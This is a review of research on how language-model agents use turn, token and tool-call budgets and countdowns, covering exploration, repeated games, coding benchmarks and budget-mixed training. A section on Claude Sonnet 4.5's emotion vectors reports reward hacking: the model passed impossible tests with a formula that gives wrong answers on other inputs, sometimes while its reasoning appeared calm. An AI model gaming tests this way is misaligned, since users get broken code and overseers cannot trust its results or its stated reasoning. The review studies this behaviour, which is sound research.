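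Some models explore as if they had very few turns. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) told models how many queries they had and asked them to find the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. A simple program used 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point it had found. It reached 94% of the maximum with 36 queries and 97% with 48. GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, reached 85% with 36 queries and 72% with 48.

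On another task, a search through a branching tree, GPT-5 scored 63% in a single run of 48 queries. When the researchers split the 48 queries into four separate runs and kept the best result, it scored 94%. They prove that splitting the budget can't beat the best possible single run, so GPT-5 must have used the long run badly. A wrong count could cause this, but so could poor search with a correct count, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

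The same choice arises between whole attempts at a task. In one method from *VRL-Bench* (2026), a model receives its past failures and the number of trials left, then divides those trials among possible approaches. If the number were too high, some planned trials would never happen, perhaps including the best one.

Agents can also search for too long. *JET* (2026) examines agents that answer questions about large collections of code. The researchers made the agents answer after every step and found that the average score levelled off while many agents were still searching. They identified the extra steps by comparing each answer with a reference answer, which the agents didn't have, so some of the extra searching may have been reasonable caution.

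Checking work follows the same logic as exploring. For example, an agent might have a draft with a 30% chance of containing a fault, and testing, repairing and submitting the draft might each take one turn. The agent should test the draft if it has three turns left, but with only two it should submit without testing, since it couldn't repair a fault and still submit. If it has two turns but believes it has three, it will test the draft, and in 30% of cases it will find a fault, use its last turn on the repair and never submit the work.

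A model can also check too much because it has run short of new options, not just because of a wrong count. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory campaign, to divide between new candidates and repeat tests. Three models spent most of the budget on repeats because they had run short of new candidates worth trying, while another trusted single readings too readily on the artificial data set. When given a list of untested candidates, the three repeated fewer tests, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

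Saving a draft can make the count of remaining turns unnecessary. In the example with the partial answer, suppose the agent can save that answer on its first turn without ending the task, and the user will accept it if nothing better arrives. The agent then has *n* − 1 turns for full attempts and gets 0.4 if they all fail. Its expected value is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, the same as under the best plan, but it doesn't need to know *n*. A saved draft also limits the damage from a cutoff, provided the agent works on a copy.

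Notes can also reduce the number of turns the agent needs. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of steps to explore a grid and find places they had to visit in a certain order. When the harness supplied an organized record of the map and unfinished tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and its successful runs shrank from about 93 steps to 66. JafariRaviz and colleagues also found that periodic summaries helped a small model search better, but their summaries pointed out unexplored areas and gave the remaining budget, so the gain may not come from note-taking alone.

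Asking for a larger budget works best before the last turn. In the first example, if asking uses one turn and a "yes" adds seven, then with three turns left, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a "yes" is above about 25%. On the last turn, the chance must be above 47%, because a refusal leaves the agent no turn to hand in its partial answer. An agent that overestimates its remaining turns may therefore ask too late, and one that underestimates them may interrupt the user to ask for turns it doesn't need.

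### Opposite effects of two underestimates

An agent should start a piece of work only if it has enough turns left to finish it. If it underestimates the turns left, it may skip work it could have finished. It may also start work it can't finish because it underestimates how many turns the work needs.

In the partial-answer example, an agent that underestimates the turns it needs can behave like one that overestimates the turns it has left, so an observer couldn't tell from the behavior alone which number was wrong. Each try has a 20% chance of producing a full solution, so a solution takes five tries on average. If the agent believes the chance is 50%, it expects to need only two. On its last turn it will then prefer another try, which it values at 0.5, to the certain 0.4. It therefore never hands in the partial answer, and with three turns left its expected value is again 0.49.

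The errors can also cancel, so correcting one of them can make the decision worse.

| | Truth | What the agent believes | After a countdown corrects the turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Turns needed | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Decision | Don't start | Doesn't start | Starts and runs out |

Lin and colleagues found that models usually underestimate the tokens they still need. Giving such a model a correct count of the tokens it has left removes a reason to stop early but doesn't correct its underestimate of the work, so it may start more jobs that it can't complete.

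### Known last rounds in repeated games

A count of the turns left also matters in dealings with others, because it shows how much time remains to reward or punish what someone does now. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

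When both players know which round is last, reasoning backward from it predicts that they will defect in every round. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) formally proves the same result for a game in which one player gives up some of its own payoff to help another.

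The argument fails if the end is uncertain. Against a partner who never forgives, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. Defecting is worthwhile only if the player expects fewer than one more round, so the game must have a more than 50% chance of ending after each round.

An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 play games with a known end after ten rounds. GPT-4 mostly defected, and it never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even though that partner cooperated in every later round. This fits backward induction, but it is doubtful that the known end was the cause. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again in the third round, although the number of rounds was the same. The study also had no version with an unknown end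 for comparison.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models what it was. The models played each other and simple fixed strategies. The table shows the share of choices in which each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
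| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The theory predicts Gemini's collapse at 75%, and Gemini mentioned the possible end of the match in 146 of the 148 explanations that the researchers' coding models classified at that level. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, and the tournament's fixed rules, which gave more copies to high scorers, eliminated it. GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% probably doesn't mean that it became friendlier, because most matches at 75% last only one round, which gives a model that starts by cooperating few chances to retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

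In one experiment, people cooperated 21% of the time in games of exactly four rounds and 38% of the time in games with a 75% chance of continuing after each round, which also last four rounds on average. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated the experiment with six language models. The models also cooperated more when another round was possible, but they adapted less to changes in the game than people did.

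This applies only if researchers tell the players when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95% through the last of fifteen rounds, but the prompts never disclosed the number of rounds, so the players could reasonably keep cooperating. The paper's first version mistakenly compared these rates with the prediction for games with a known end, and the second version corrects this.

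Newer models vary widely in how they respond to knowing when a game will end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games whose prompts stated the number of rounds. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, then dropped to 0% in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% in every round.

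Gemini's sudden drop shows that it identified the last round, which was easy because the prompt listed all the earlier ones. Claude's gradual decline from nearly 100% is harder to interpret because much of it may have been retaliation. Some opponents always defected, and Claude cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a defection. The Claude and Gemini models in this comparison played mainly against fixed strategies, and the most advanced ones played only one match per setting.

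Some models respond to whether a game has a fixed or uncertain end without taking into account which round they are in. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a game where four players can put tokens into a shared pot. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so its contributor loses 0.6. The models contributed more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, but they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt identified it.

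A wrong count would therefore affect some models much more than others. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points. If the player thinks the ninth round is the last, it defects then, the partner retaliates in the tenth, and the total falls to 30. If it expects an eleventh round, it cooperates throughout and also gets 30. A model that always defects earns 14 however many rounds it expects.

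## What agents do when they are shown a countdown

A countdown shows an agent the correct number of turns or tokens it has left, but the agent still has to use that number when it chooses its next action. Researchers have tested whether agents do this by running them on the same tasks with and without a countdown. The countdown helped web-search agents a little and some coding agents a lot. Other agents did no better with it or never mentioned it.

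### A visible budget for web search

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested countdowns on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agents had one tool for querying a search engine and another for opening web pages. A run ended when the agent gave an answer or used up its budget for either tool.

The baseline agent alternated between reasoning and tool calls and had no information about its budget. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro did on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

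| Limit per tool | Countdown | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | No | 12.4% | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 made almost no difference because the baseline agent reached 50 on fewer than 1% of the questions. It usually stopped far below that, once it had an answer it accepted or judged that it was stuck.

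Budget Tracker, a plug-in, adds a line after every tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. With a limit of ten, the agent with this countdown did about as well as the baseline with a limit of 100, while using 40% fewer searches. With a limit of 100, the countdown raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. It also raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points with two other models and on two other sets of questions.

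These gains are small, and the paper treats differences of this size inconsistently. Its appendix describes the baseline's accuracy as barely changing between limits of 30 and 100 calls, but it rose by 2.1 points, slightly more than the countdown added. So a larger budget alone helped a little, up to about 50 calls.

Budget Tracker is also more than a countdown, because its prompt includes advice for each level of the budget.

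| Share of budget left | Advice on searches | Advice on pages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Three to five varied queries at once | Up to two or three |
| 30 to 70% | Two or three precise queries | One or two |
| 10 to 30% | One tightly focused query | At most one |
| Under 10% | One query or page in total, and only if essential | |

The study didn't test agents that received the numbers without the advice, so it can't show how much each contributed. An agent might do better only because its prompt tells it to start with several varied queries.

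The effect was much larger on software. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified and limited the number of tool calls it could make. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 tasks with simulated retail customers.

| Task | Limit on tool calls | Solved without countdown | Solved with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
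| Customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On software tasks, agents without a countdown used an average of 46 of their 50 calls, so many of them must have reached the limit. Raising the limit to 60 increased their success rate to 53.2%, still slightly below the 55.4% that agents with a countdown reached in 50. The countdown and its advice therefore helped slightly more than ten extra tool calls did.

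### How BATS decides whether to dig deeper

The same paper introduces BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), a larger system built around the countdown. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones that can produce candidate answers and narrow ones that can check them. It then keeps a branching checklist of steps, marks each as done, failed or pending, and records how many calls it used.

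When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check every clue in the question and label it satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. In an invented example, a question asks for a novelist who trained as a doctor, was born in a port city and won a certain prize in 1987. The agent has found a candidate, and the model now chooses one of three actions.

- **Success.** All the clues fit. The system stores the answer and uses the rest of the budget for a new attempt.
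- **Continue.** The agent could not confirm the prize, but everything else fits and enough budget remains to look further. It keeps working on this candidate.
- **Pivot.** The novelist won the prize in a different year, repeated searches have failed, or too little budget remains to finish the current plan. The agent drops the plan and tries another.

Before continuing or pivoting, the model summarizes its useful findings and the reason for the failure, and writes advice for the next attempt. The run ends when either tool's budget runs out, and a model then picks the best stored answer.

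The rule sets no numerical threshold for "enough budget", so the model has to compare the calls it has left with the calls it still needs, and the countdown shows only the first. Liu and colleagues note that models often underestimate how much they use, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' results on tokens. A model that does this would tend to continue when it should pivot. Pivoting because the budget is low also makes sense only if the new plan needs fewer calls than the old one.

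BATS almost doubled the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, but the countdown accounts for a small part of the gain.

| System, with a limit of 100 per tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.6% |
| Baseline with Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| BATS, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% |
| Full BATS | 24.6% |

Two of the twelve extra points came from the countdown and its advice, about four from planning and checking, and about six from making further attempts after the first verified answer. The full system also used much more of its budget, about 87 searches and 14 page visits per question, and cost about $1.10 compared with 10 cents for the baseline. But the extra spending doesn't explain the whole advantage. On a Chinese-language set of questions, the version of BATS that stops early got over 37% right at about 23 cents per question. Running the baseline repeatedly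 and taking a majority vote gave a similar result but cost more than 50 cents.

### A step count that made no difference

In 2026 a researcher tested a simpler countdown on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a practice application to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Gemma had up to 30 steps per run. The researcher ran each of three exercises 100 times with a count of the remaining steps and 100 times without it, then excluded 95 of the 600 runs because of a technical fault.

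Gemma found the flag in 67.6% of the runs without the count and 65.5% of the runs with it. With about 250 runs in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of ten percentage points to a gain of six. The test therefore rules out a gain as large as the one on software with a limit of 50, but not a gain of two points like the one on BrowseComp.

The researcher then read Gemma's reasoning and noticed that when it mentioned its limit, the run almost always failed. In such runs, it typically wrote that it had two steps left or needed to be efficient. This suggested that thinking about the limit might contribute to failure.

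Timing is a simpler explanation. The median first mention came at step 28 of 30, and a run that finds the flag at step 12 ends there, before such remarks usually appear. Suppose 65 of 100 runs succeed, 60 of them before step 28. Of the 40 runs still going at that point, five succeed and 35 fail. If some of those 40 mention the limit at random, about 88% of the runs that mention it will fail, compared with 35% of all runs, even though mentioning it has no effect on the outcome.

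A fairer comparison would match each run that mentioned the limit with runs that were still unsolved at the same step but had not mentioned it. Even this would not show the direction of causation, because a run that is going badly gives the model more reason to think about time. A reader suggested this explanation to the researcher, who agreed that it made more sense than the original interpretation. A proper test would insert a reminder at a random step, say the tenth, in some runs but not others.

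The overall result is also evidence against the claim. If thinking about the limit ruined many runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the group with the count should have done clearly worse, unless the count also helped other runs by about as much.

Gemma often formed new theories in its last steps, when it had no time to test them. The researcher took this as a sign that the model registered the count without using it, since it could have changed course earlier. But these exercises give no credit for a partial result. Unlike the agent in the earlier partial-answer example, Gemma had nothing to hand in, so it lost nothing by trying one more idea on the last step. A count could still help such an agent drop a slow approach in time to try another.

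In a follow-up of 400 runs, the researcher gave Gemma a tool for ending the run. Without the step count, Gemma never used the tool or mentioned it in its reasoning. With the count, it used the tool in about 2% of runs, always when no steps were left. Completion rates did not change, as expected, because an abandoned run and a failed run both end without a flag. Lin and colleagues found that models could identify some failing runs when asked, but Gemma had to consider this unprompted, so its rare use of the tool doesn't show that a model can't recognize a hopeless run.

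### Turn limits with reminders

Coding agents can gain more from a countdown because they often have some work to save. In *More with Less*, first released in 2025, Gao and Peng (2026) ran three models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They first let each model work without a limit and recorded how many turns it used. Then they set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those turn counts and told the agent after every turn how many it had left.

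The harness saved an agent's changes only if the agent declared the task done, so an agent that ran out of turns had no changes saved. Gao and Peng estimated the results without reminders by taking the runs that had no turn limit and counting each one that used more turns than the limit as a failure. Each cell of the table gives the share of problems solved with reminders, followed by this estimate.

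| Model | No limit | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 60% / 24% | 63% / 46% | 71% / 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 49% / 24% | 57% / 40% | 57% / 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 26% / 20% | 52% / 39% | 65% / 54% |

The estimate is reasonable, since an agent can't react to a limit it doesn't know about. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the smallest differences in the table could be chance, but chance can't explain Claude's 36-point difference.

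Most of the benefit came from finishing on time. At the tightest limit, Claude left no changes in 16 of its reminded runs, compared with 73 in the estimate. A harness that saved whatever the agent had written at the cutoff would probably reduce the advantage of reminders. Gemini's tightest limit was only 19 turns, and it left no changes in 63 runs even with reminders. A countdown helps little when the agent can't produce a usable solution in the time it has.

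The paper also argues that pressure can improve an agent's work, because Gemini solved 65% of the problems with the loosest limit and 63% without one, a difference of two problems. In one of these, the agent with a limit found the fault in 35 turns, while the agent without one misread an error message and was still undoing its own changes when it finished after 82 turns. Over ten repeats of this problem, the agent succeeded eight times with a limit and four times without one, which suggests that the limit helped, but the difference could still be luck.

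Gao and Peng's preferred method starts with a low turn limit and grants one extension if the agent runs out. For Claude, they compared a fixed limit of 52 turns with a limit of 44 that could be extended by eight. Claude solved 63 problems with the fixed limit and 64 with the extendable one, which cost 16% less. Across the three models and two pairs of limits, the extendable limit cost 6 to 24% less, and the number of problems solved changed by at most three.

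Both versions of Claude could use 52 turns, but the one whose countdown started at 44 used about four fewer per problem. The paper's explanation is that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy problems. That can't explain the saving, because an agent that finishes in 20 turns never uses the other 32. The saving must come from a change in behavior, which is good evidence that agents act on a turn countdown. The method therefore works by understating the agent's allowance, and an agent that learned to expect the extension might stop hurrying.

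Liu and colleagues' later software test ran agents with a limit but no countdown, something Gao and Peng had only estimated. Benchmark designers have also begun to add warnings to their harnesses. *ProgramBench* (2026) prompts agents to wrap up when fewer than 20 steps or ten minutes remain. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) adds a count of the commands used, because without it agents tended to use all 120 commands on exploring and submit nothing.

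### A token counter that agents ignored

Ramp, a company that sells spending controls to businesses, got a very different result. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified with a budget of 50,000 tokens. Its prompt included a live count of the tokens used and remaining, and a warning that the task would fail if the agent went over. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of turns did not meaningfully change.

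Ramp then told the agents that their score would fall as they used more tokens, again without effect. It also gave them a tool for requesting a larger budget, but they never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

An agent can act on a number without mentioning it, so the agents' silence about the counter is weaker evidence than the unchanged results. But Ramp doesn't publish the success rates or say what share of runs reached 50,000 tokens. If most agents finished well below the limit, the counter had little chance to affect what they did.

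Ramp next required agents that reached the limit to choose between more budget and stopping. They chose more budget 97% of the time when this was the default and 79% when the prompt presented the options neutrally. This large effect of wording suggests that the agents were not judging their progress carefully. Continuing was still reasonable, because their job was to finish the task and they gained nothing by stopping.

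Ramp concludes that a separate system should control spending, which is the kind of product it sells. Its test gives only modest support for this. Each of six models reviewed 100 unfinished runs, half of which would have succeeded with a larger budget. A model scored one point for approving a run that would succeed, zero for approving one that would fail, and half a point for denying any run. It should therefore approve a run when it judged the chance of success to be above 50%.

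| Reviewing model | Correct from the work alone | With good advice | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

With 100 runs, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. The article says the other four approved almost every request, but it reports approval rates of only 53 to 59% for them. A short recommendation from a supposed colleague also easily swayed the models. When Ramp gave them the true chance of success for each run, all six made the right choice every time. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't tell whether the work would succeed, so a count of the tokens left would not have solved their problem.

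### Testing a budget message against a neutral one

A countdown adds text to the prompt, and any extra text might change how a model behaves. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with a placebo sentence of similar length about something else. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B repaired short faulty programs. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and each group had 544 runs.

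| Limit enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | The token budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% |
| Yes | The token budget | 57.9% |

The budget sentence improved results by 4.4 points, but the placebo sentence improved them by 7.2, so the information about the budget had no measurable benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sentences runs from 6.2 points worse with the budget sentence to 0.7 points better.

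The researchers also showed some agents a countdown on every turn. These agents repaired 58.0% of the programs, compared with 58.7% for agents that received a neutral message on every turn. Each group had only 138 runs, so this comparison could miss an effect of ten percentage points.

The placebo sentence described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations, which Nabi and colleagues acknowledge could have changed the model's behavior. They tested only one placebo sentence, so a more neutral one might have helped less and made the budget sentence look better by comparison.

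Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the other experiments, none of which had a placebo. The two-point gain on BrowseComp is small enough that a longer prompt could have caused it, whatever its content. The gains of 19 points in Liu and colleagues' software test and 36 points in Gao and Peng's are probably too large to be caused by prompt length alone.

### When a countdown helps

The experiments differ in what the agent could do with the number.

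| Experiment | What the countdown measured | What happened to work at the cutoff | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Peng | Turns | Lost unless the agent had declared the task done | Large gains at most limits |
| Liu and colleagues, software | Tool calls | Probably lost unless submitted | Large gain |
| Gemma | Steps | No credit for partial work | None found |
| Nabi and colleagues | Tokens | The harness had already tested each attempt | None found |
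| Ramp | Tokens | Lost | None found |

A countdown is most useful when an agent has work it could lose, because it then has a reason to stop exploring and submit while it still can. Nabi and colleagues' agent wrote a complete program on every turn and the harness tested each one immediately, so the agent had nothing to gain by submitting early. Gemma had no partial result to submit.

Ramp's result is the hardest to explain, because its agents did have work to lose. Liu and colleagues found a large gain using the same benchmark and the same minimal harness, mini-swe-agent. But they used a different model, and their prompt advised the agent how to respond to each level of the budget, while Ramp's counter came with only a warning.

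The unit of the limit is another possible reason. An agent with three tool calls left can plan to make an edit, run the tests and submit, but to plan this way with 3,000 tokens left, it must predict how many tokens each action will use, and models are bad at this. Nabi and colleagues also suggest that limits on turns might produce a different result from theirs, because an agent can count its remaining actions exactly.

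Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model the same software problems with no message, a placebo message, a bare countdown or a countdown with advice. Each countdown would have one version that counts tool calls and another that counts tokens, with limits chosen to cut off the same share of runs. Repeating the test in a harness that saves unfinished work would show how much of the benefit comes from submitting on time. Models may also need practice with such numbers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a method that shows agents their remaining budget during training as well.

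A countdown can't correct an agent's misunderstanding of its task. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to find an efficient way to process a very large workload. Many used up the budget, and some of these improved substantially when the researchers let them continue. But in 39 of the 60 runs, the agent stopped because it had marked the task complete. One agent concluded that its workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

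### Desperation as a token budget runs down

A countdown may also affect an agent in ways that its messages don't reveal. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vector captures what is distinctive about an emotion such as "desperate" or "calm". They could measure how strongly that vector was present in the model's activity as it processed any other text.

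In a long session with Claude Code, the model had used much of its token budget and still had tasks to finish. When it wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient," the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector became less active.

This single example doesn't show how often a low budget has this effect, especially since the researchers found their examples by searching the transcripts in which each vector was most active. The paper also doesn't give the session's limit, so the model may have had plenty of tokens left, and the paper doesn't compare sessions with and without a countdown.

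The evidence that this pattern can cause shortcuts comes from a different experiment. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function could. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sum almost instantly. In one run, the model checked only ten numbers for even spacing and then applied the formula. Its program passed the tests but would give wrong answers for many other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing the tests without doing the intended task.

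The researchers then strengthened or weakened each vector inside the model while it worked, a technique called steering. Sonnet 4.5 cheated on about 5% of attempts with the "desperate" vector at its weakest setting and about 70% with it at its strongest. Strengthening the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to 10%. On the task with the list of numbers, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering, and a moderate change to either vector could raise this to 100% or lower it to zero.

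The researchers did not test whether a shrinking token budget makes Claude desperate enough to cut corners. Their steering experiment used impossible tests, not low budgets, and they did not check whether the "desperate" vector was active when the model wrapped up work early. The connection may seem plausible because Sonnet 4.5 is also the model in which Cognition found context anxiety. The researchers could test it by weakening the vector in long sessions with a countdown. If the model then stopped hurrying, the vector would be part of the cause.

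Telling Sonnet 4.5 that it has few tokens left doesn't always make its work worse. The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* reports a test of 250 requests. When the model was told that it had about 500 tokens left but actually had 8,000, its plans were 35% shorter and it still got every task right. When it had a real limit of 250 tokens that it didn't know about, its answer was cut off 82% of the time. The test used single replies rather than long runs, but the results suggest that a stated limit can help the model plan a shorter answer.

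The experiments measured activity and behavior, not experience, so they don't show whether Claude feels desperate. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the research, states that the findings don't tell us whether models feel anything. The vectors come from stories about fictional characters, and they also respond to the emotions of users and of people in documents. They mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the next few words, not a lasting mood.

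The finding does show that the pattern affects what the model does. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares the pattern to exam anxiety, which motivates people to study. But an observer can't rely on the model's tone to detect it. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

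## Training agents for different turn limits

An agent may ignore a countdown because its training gave it no reason to use one. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a program scores each finished run, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring runs more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the agent solved the task within the limit, so a solution on turn 2 scores no higher than one on turn 10. The agent can therefore learn to work in a way that needs most of the turns it had in training.

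Suppose one agent writes its first program carefully and solves the task on the first turn 40% of the time, but has only a 5% chance on each later turn. Another submits quick drafts, learns from the error messages, and has a 20% chance on every turn. With ten turns, the quick drafter solves 89% of tasks and the careful agent 62%. With two turns, the quick drafter solves 36% and the careful agent 43%. Training with a ten-turn limit would favor quick drafts, which would solve fewer tasks for a user who allows only two turns.

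### Measuring success by runs and turns

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure that can reveal this dependence. Pass@(*K*,*T*) is the probability that at least one of *K* independent runs solves a task when each run may take at most *T* turns. Researchers estimate it from a larger set of runs. If *n* runs with the same limit include *c* successes, then

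Pass@(*K*,*T*) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of 16 runs succeed and *K* is 8, the result is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. A single run succeeds only 12.5% of the time, so a high score at *K* = 8 can describe an agent that usually fails.

Raising *K* shows whether an agent can solve a task at all, and raising *T* shows whether more turns help. Zhai and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions that need two linked searches. In single runs, the untrained model scored 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. With 64 runs per question, the trained model solved 81% of the questions at least once and the untrained model 77%. They conclude that training let the agent solve problems it could not solve before. This conclusion rests on few questions. Of the 100 tested, the trained model solved five that the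 untrained model had missed in all 64 runs, and missed one that the untrained model had solved.

### What training at the full limit improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) held *K* at 8 and varied *T*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, at the full limit for each kind of task. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent has up to ten turns to write a program and revise it using test results. Training raised the larger model's score from 56.8% to 66.5% at the full limit, but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% at a quarter of the limit. The tight limit can't have caused this drop by making tasks impossible, as it does for some tasks, because the agent writes a complete program every turn and the first one could pass.

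The researchers then compared single actions by giving the trained and untrained 4B models the same situation and history and sampling 16 possible next actions from each. For DeepCoder-MT, they scored each action by the share of tests the program passed. For FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they calculated the exact value of each move by working backward from the last turn.

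| Situations compared | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from ordinary runs | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |

The table gives the share of situations in which the trained model's actions were better than the untrained model's. In ordinary situations, some of the rest may be ties, but the trained model's average quality was also no higher. After an error, the trained model did clearly better. From there it went on to finish 38.5% of tasks on DeepCoder-MT and 51.3% on FrozenLake, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the untrained model.

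This fits the example of the quick drafter. An agent with plenty of turns practices repairing mistakes and has little reason to avoid them. On DeepCoder-MT, part of the low score for single actions may reflect a sensible choice, since a rough draft does little harm when nine turns remain. FrozenLake's scoring takes the remaining turns into account, so that explanation doesn't apply there.

The researchers created the errors in the table by making a bad move for the agent or having a weaker model damage its program. They also tested the models on 191 real failed tool calls from BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained one.

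### How BudgetMix RL works

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix RL, changes only the limits that the agent has during training.

1. For each task, the training program lists 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit, rounds each up to a whole turn and removes duplicates. A full limit of 24 turns gives 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 24.
2. It picks one of these limits at random, with equal chances.
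3. The prompt tells the model the maximum number of turns, how many it has completed and how many remain, and updates these numbers before every action. It also defines a turn, in the usual research sense.
4. The agent makes 16 attempts at the task, all with the same limit. A run that uses up its turns without success gets a reward of zero.
5. In the main version, training compares each run's reward with the average of the 16 and makes the actions in above-average runs more likely.

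Without the shared limit in step 4, a run with 24 turns would look better than one with three only because it had more chances.

Each cell in the table gives Qwen3-8B's scores without training, after training at the full limit, and after training with BudgetMix.

| Task | Full limit | Score at 25% of the limit | Score at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 turns | 34.0 / 31.9 / 40.8% | 58.5 / 78.0 / 79.6% |
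| DeepCoder-MT | 10 turns | 42.8 / 31.5 / 45.5% | 56.8 / 66.5 / 66.8% |
| BFCL | 24 turns | 4.8 / 3.8 / 10.5% | 37.8 / 45.0 / 47.2% |
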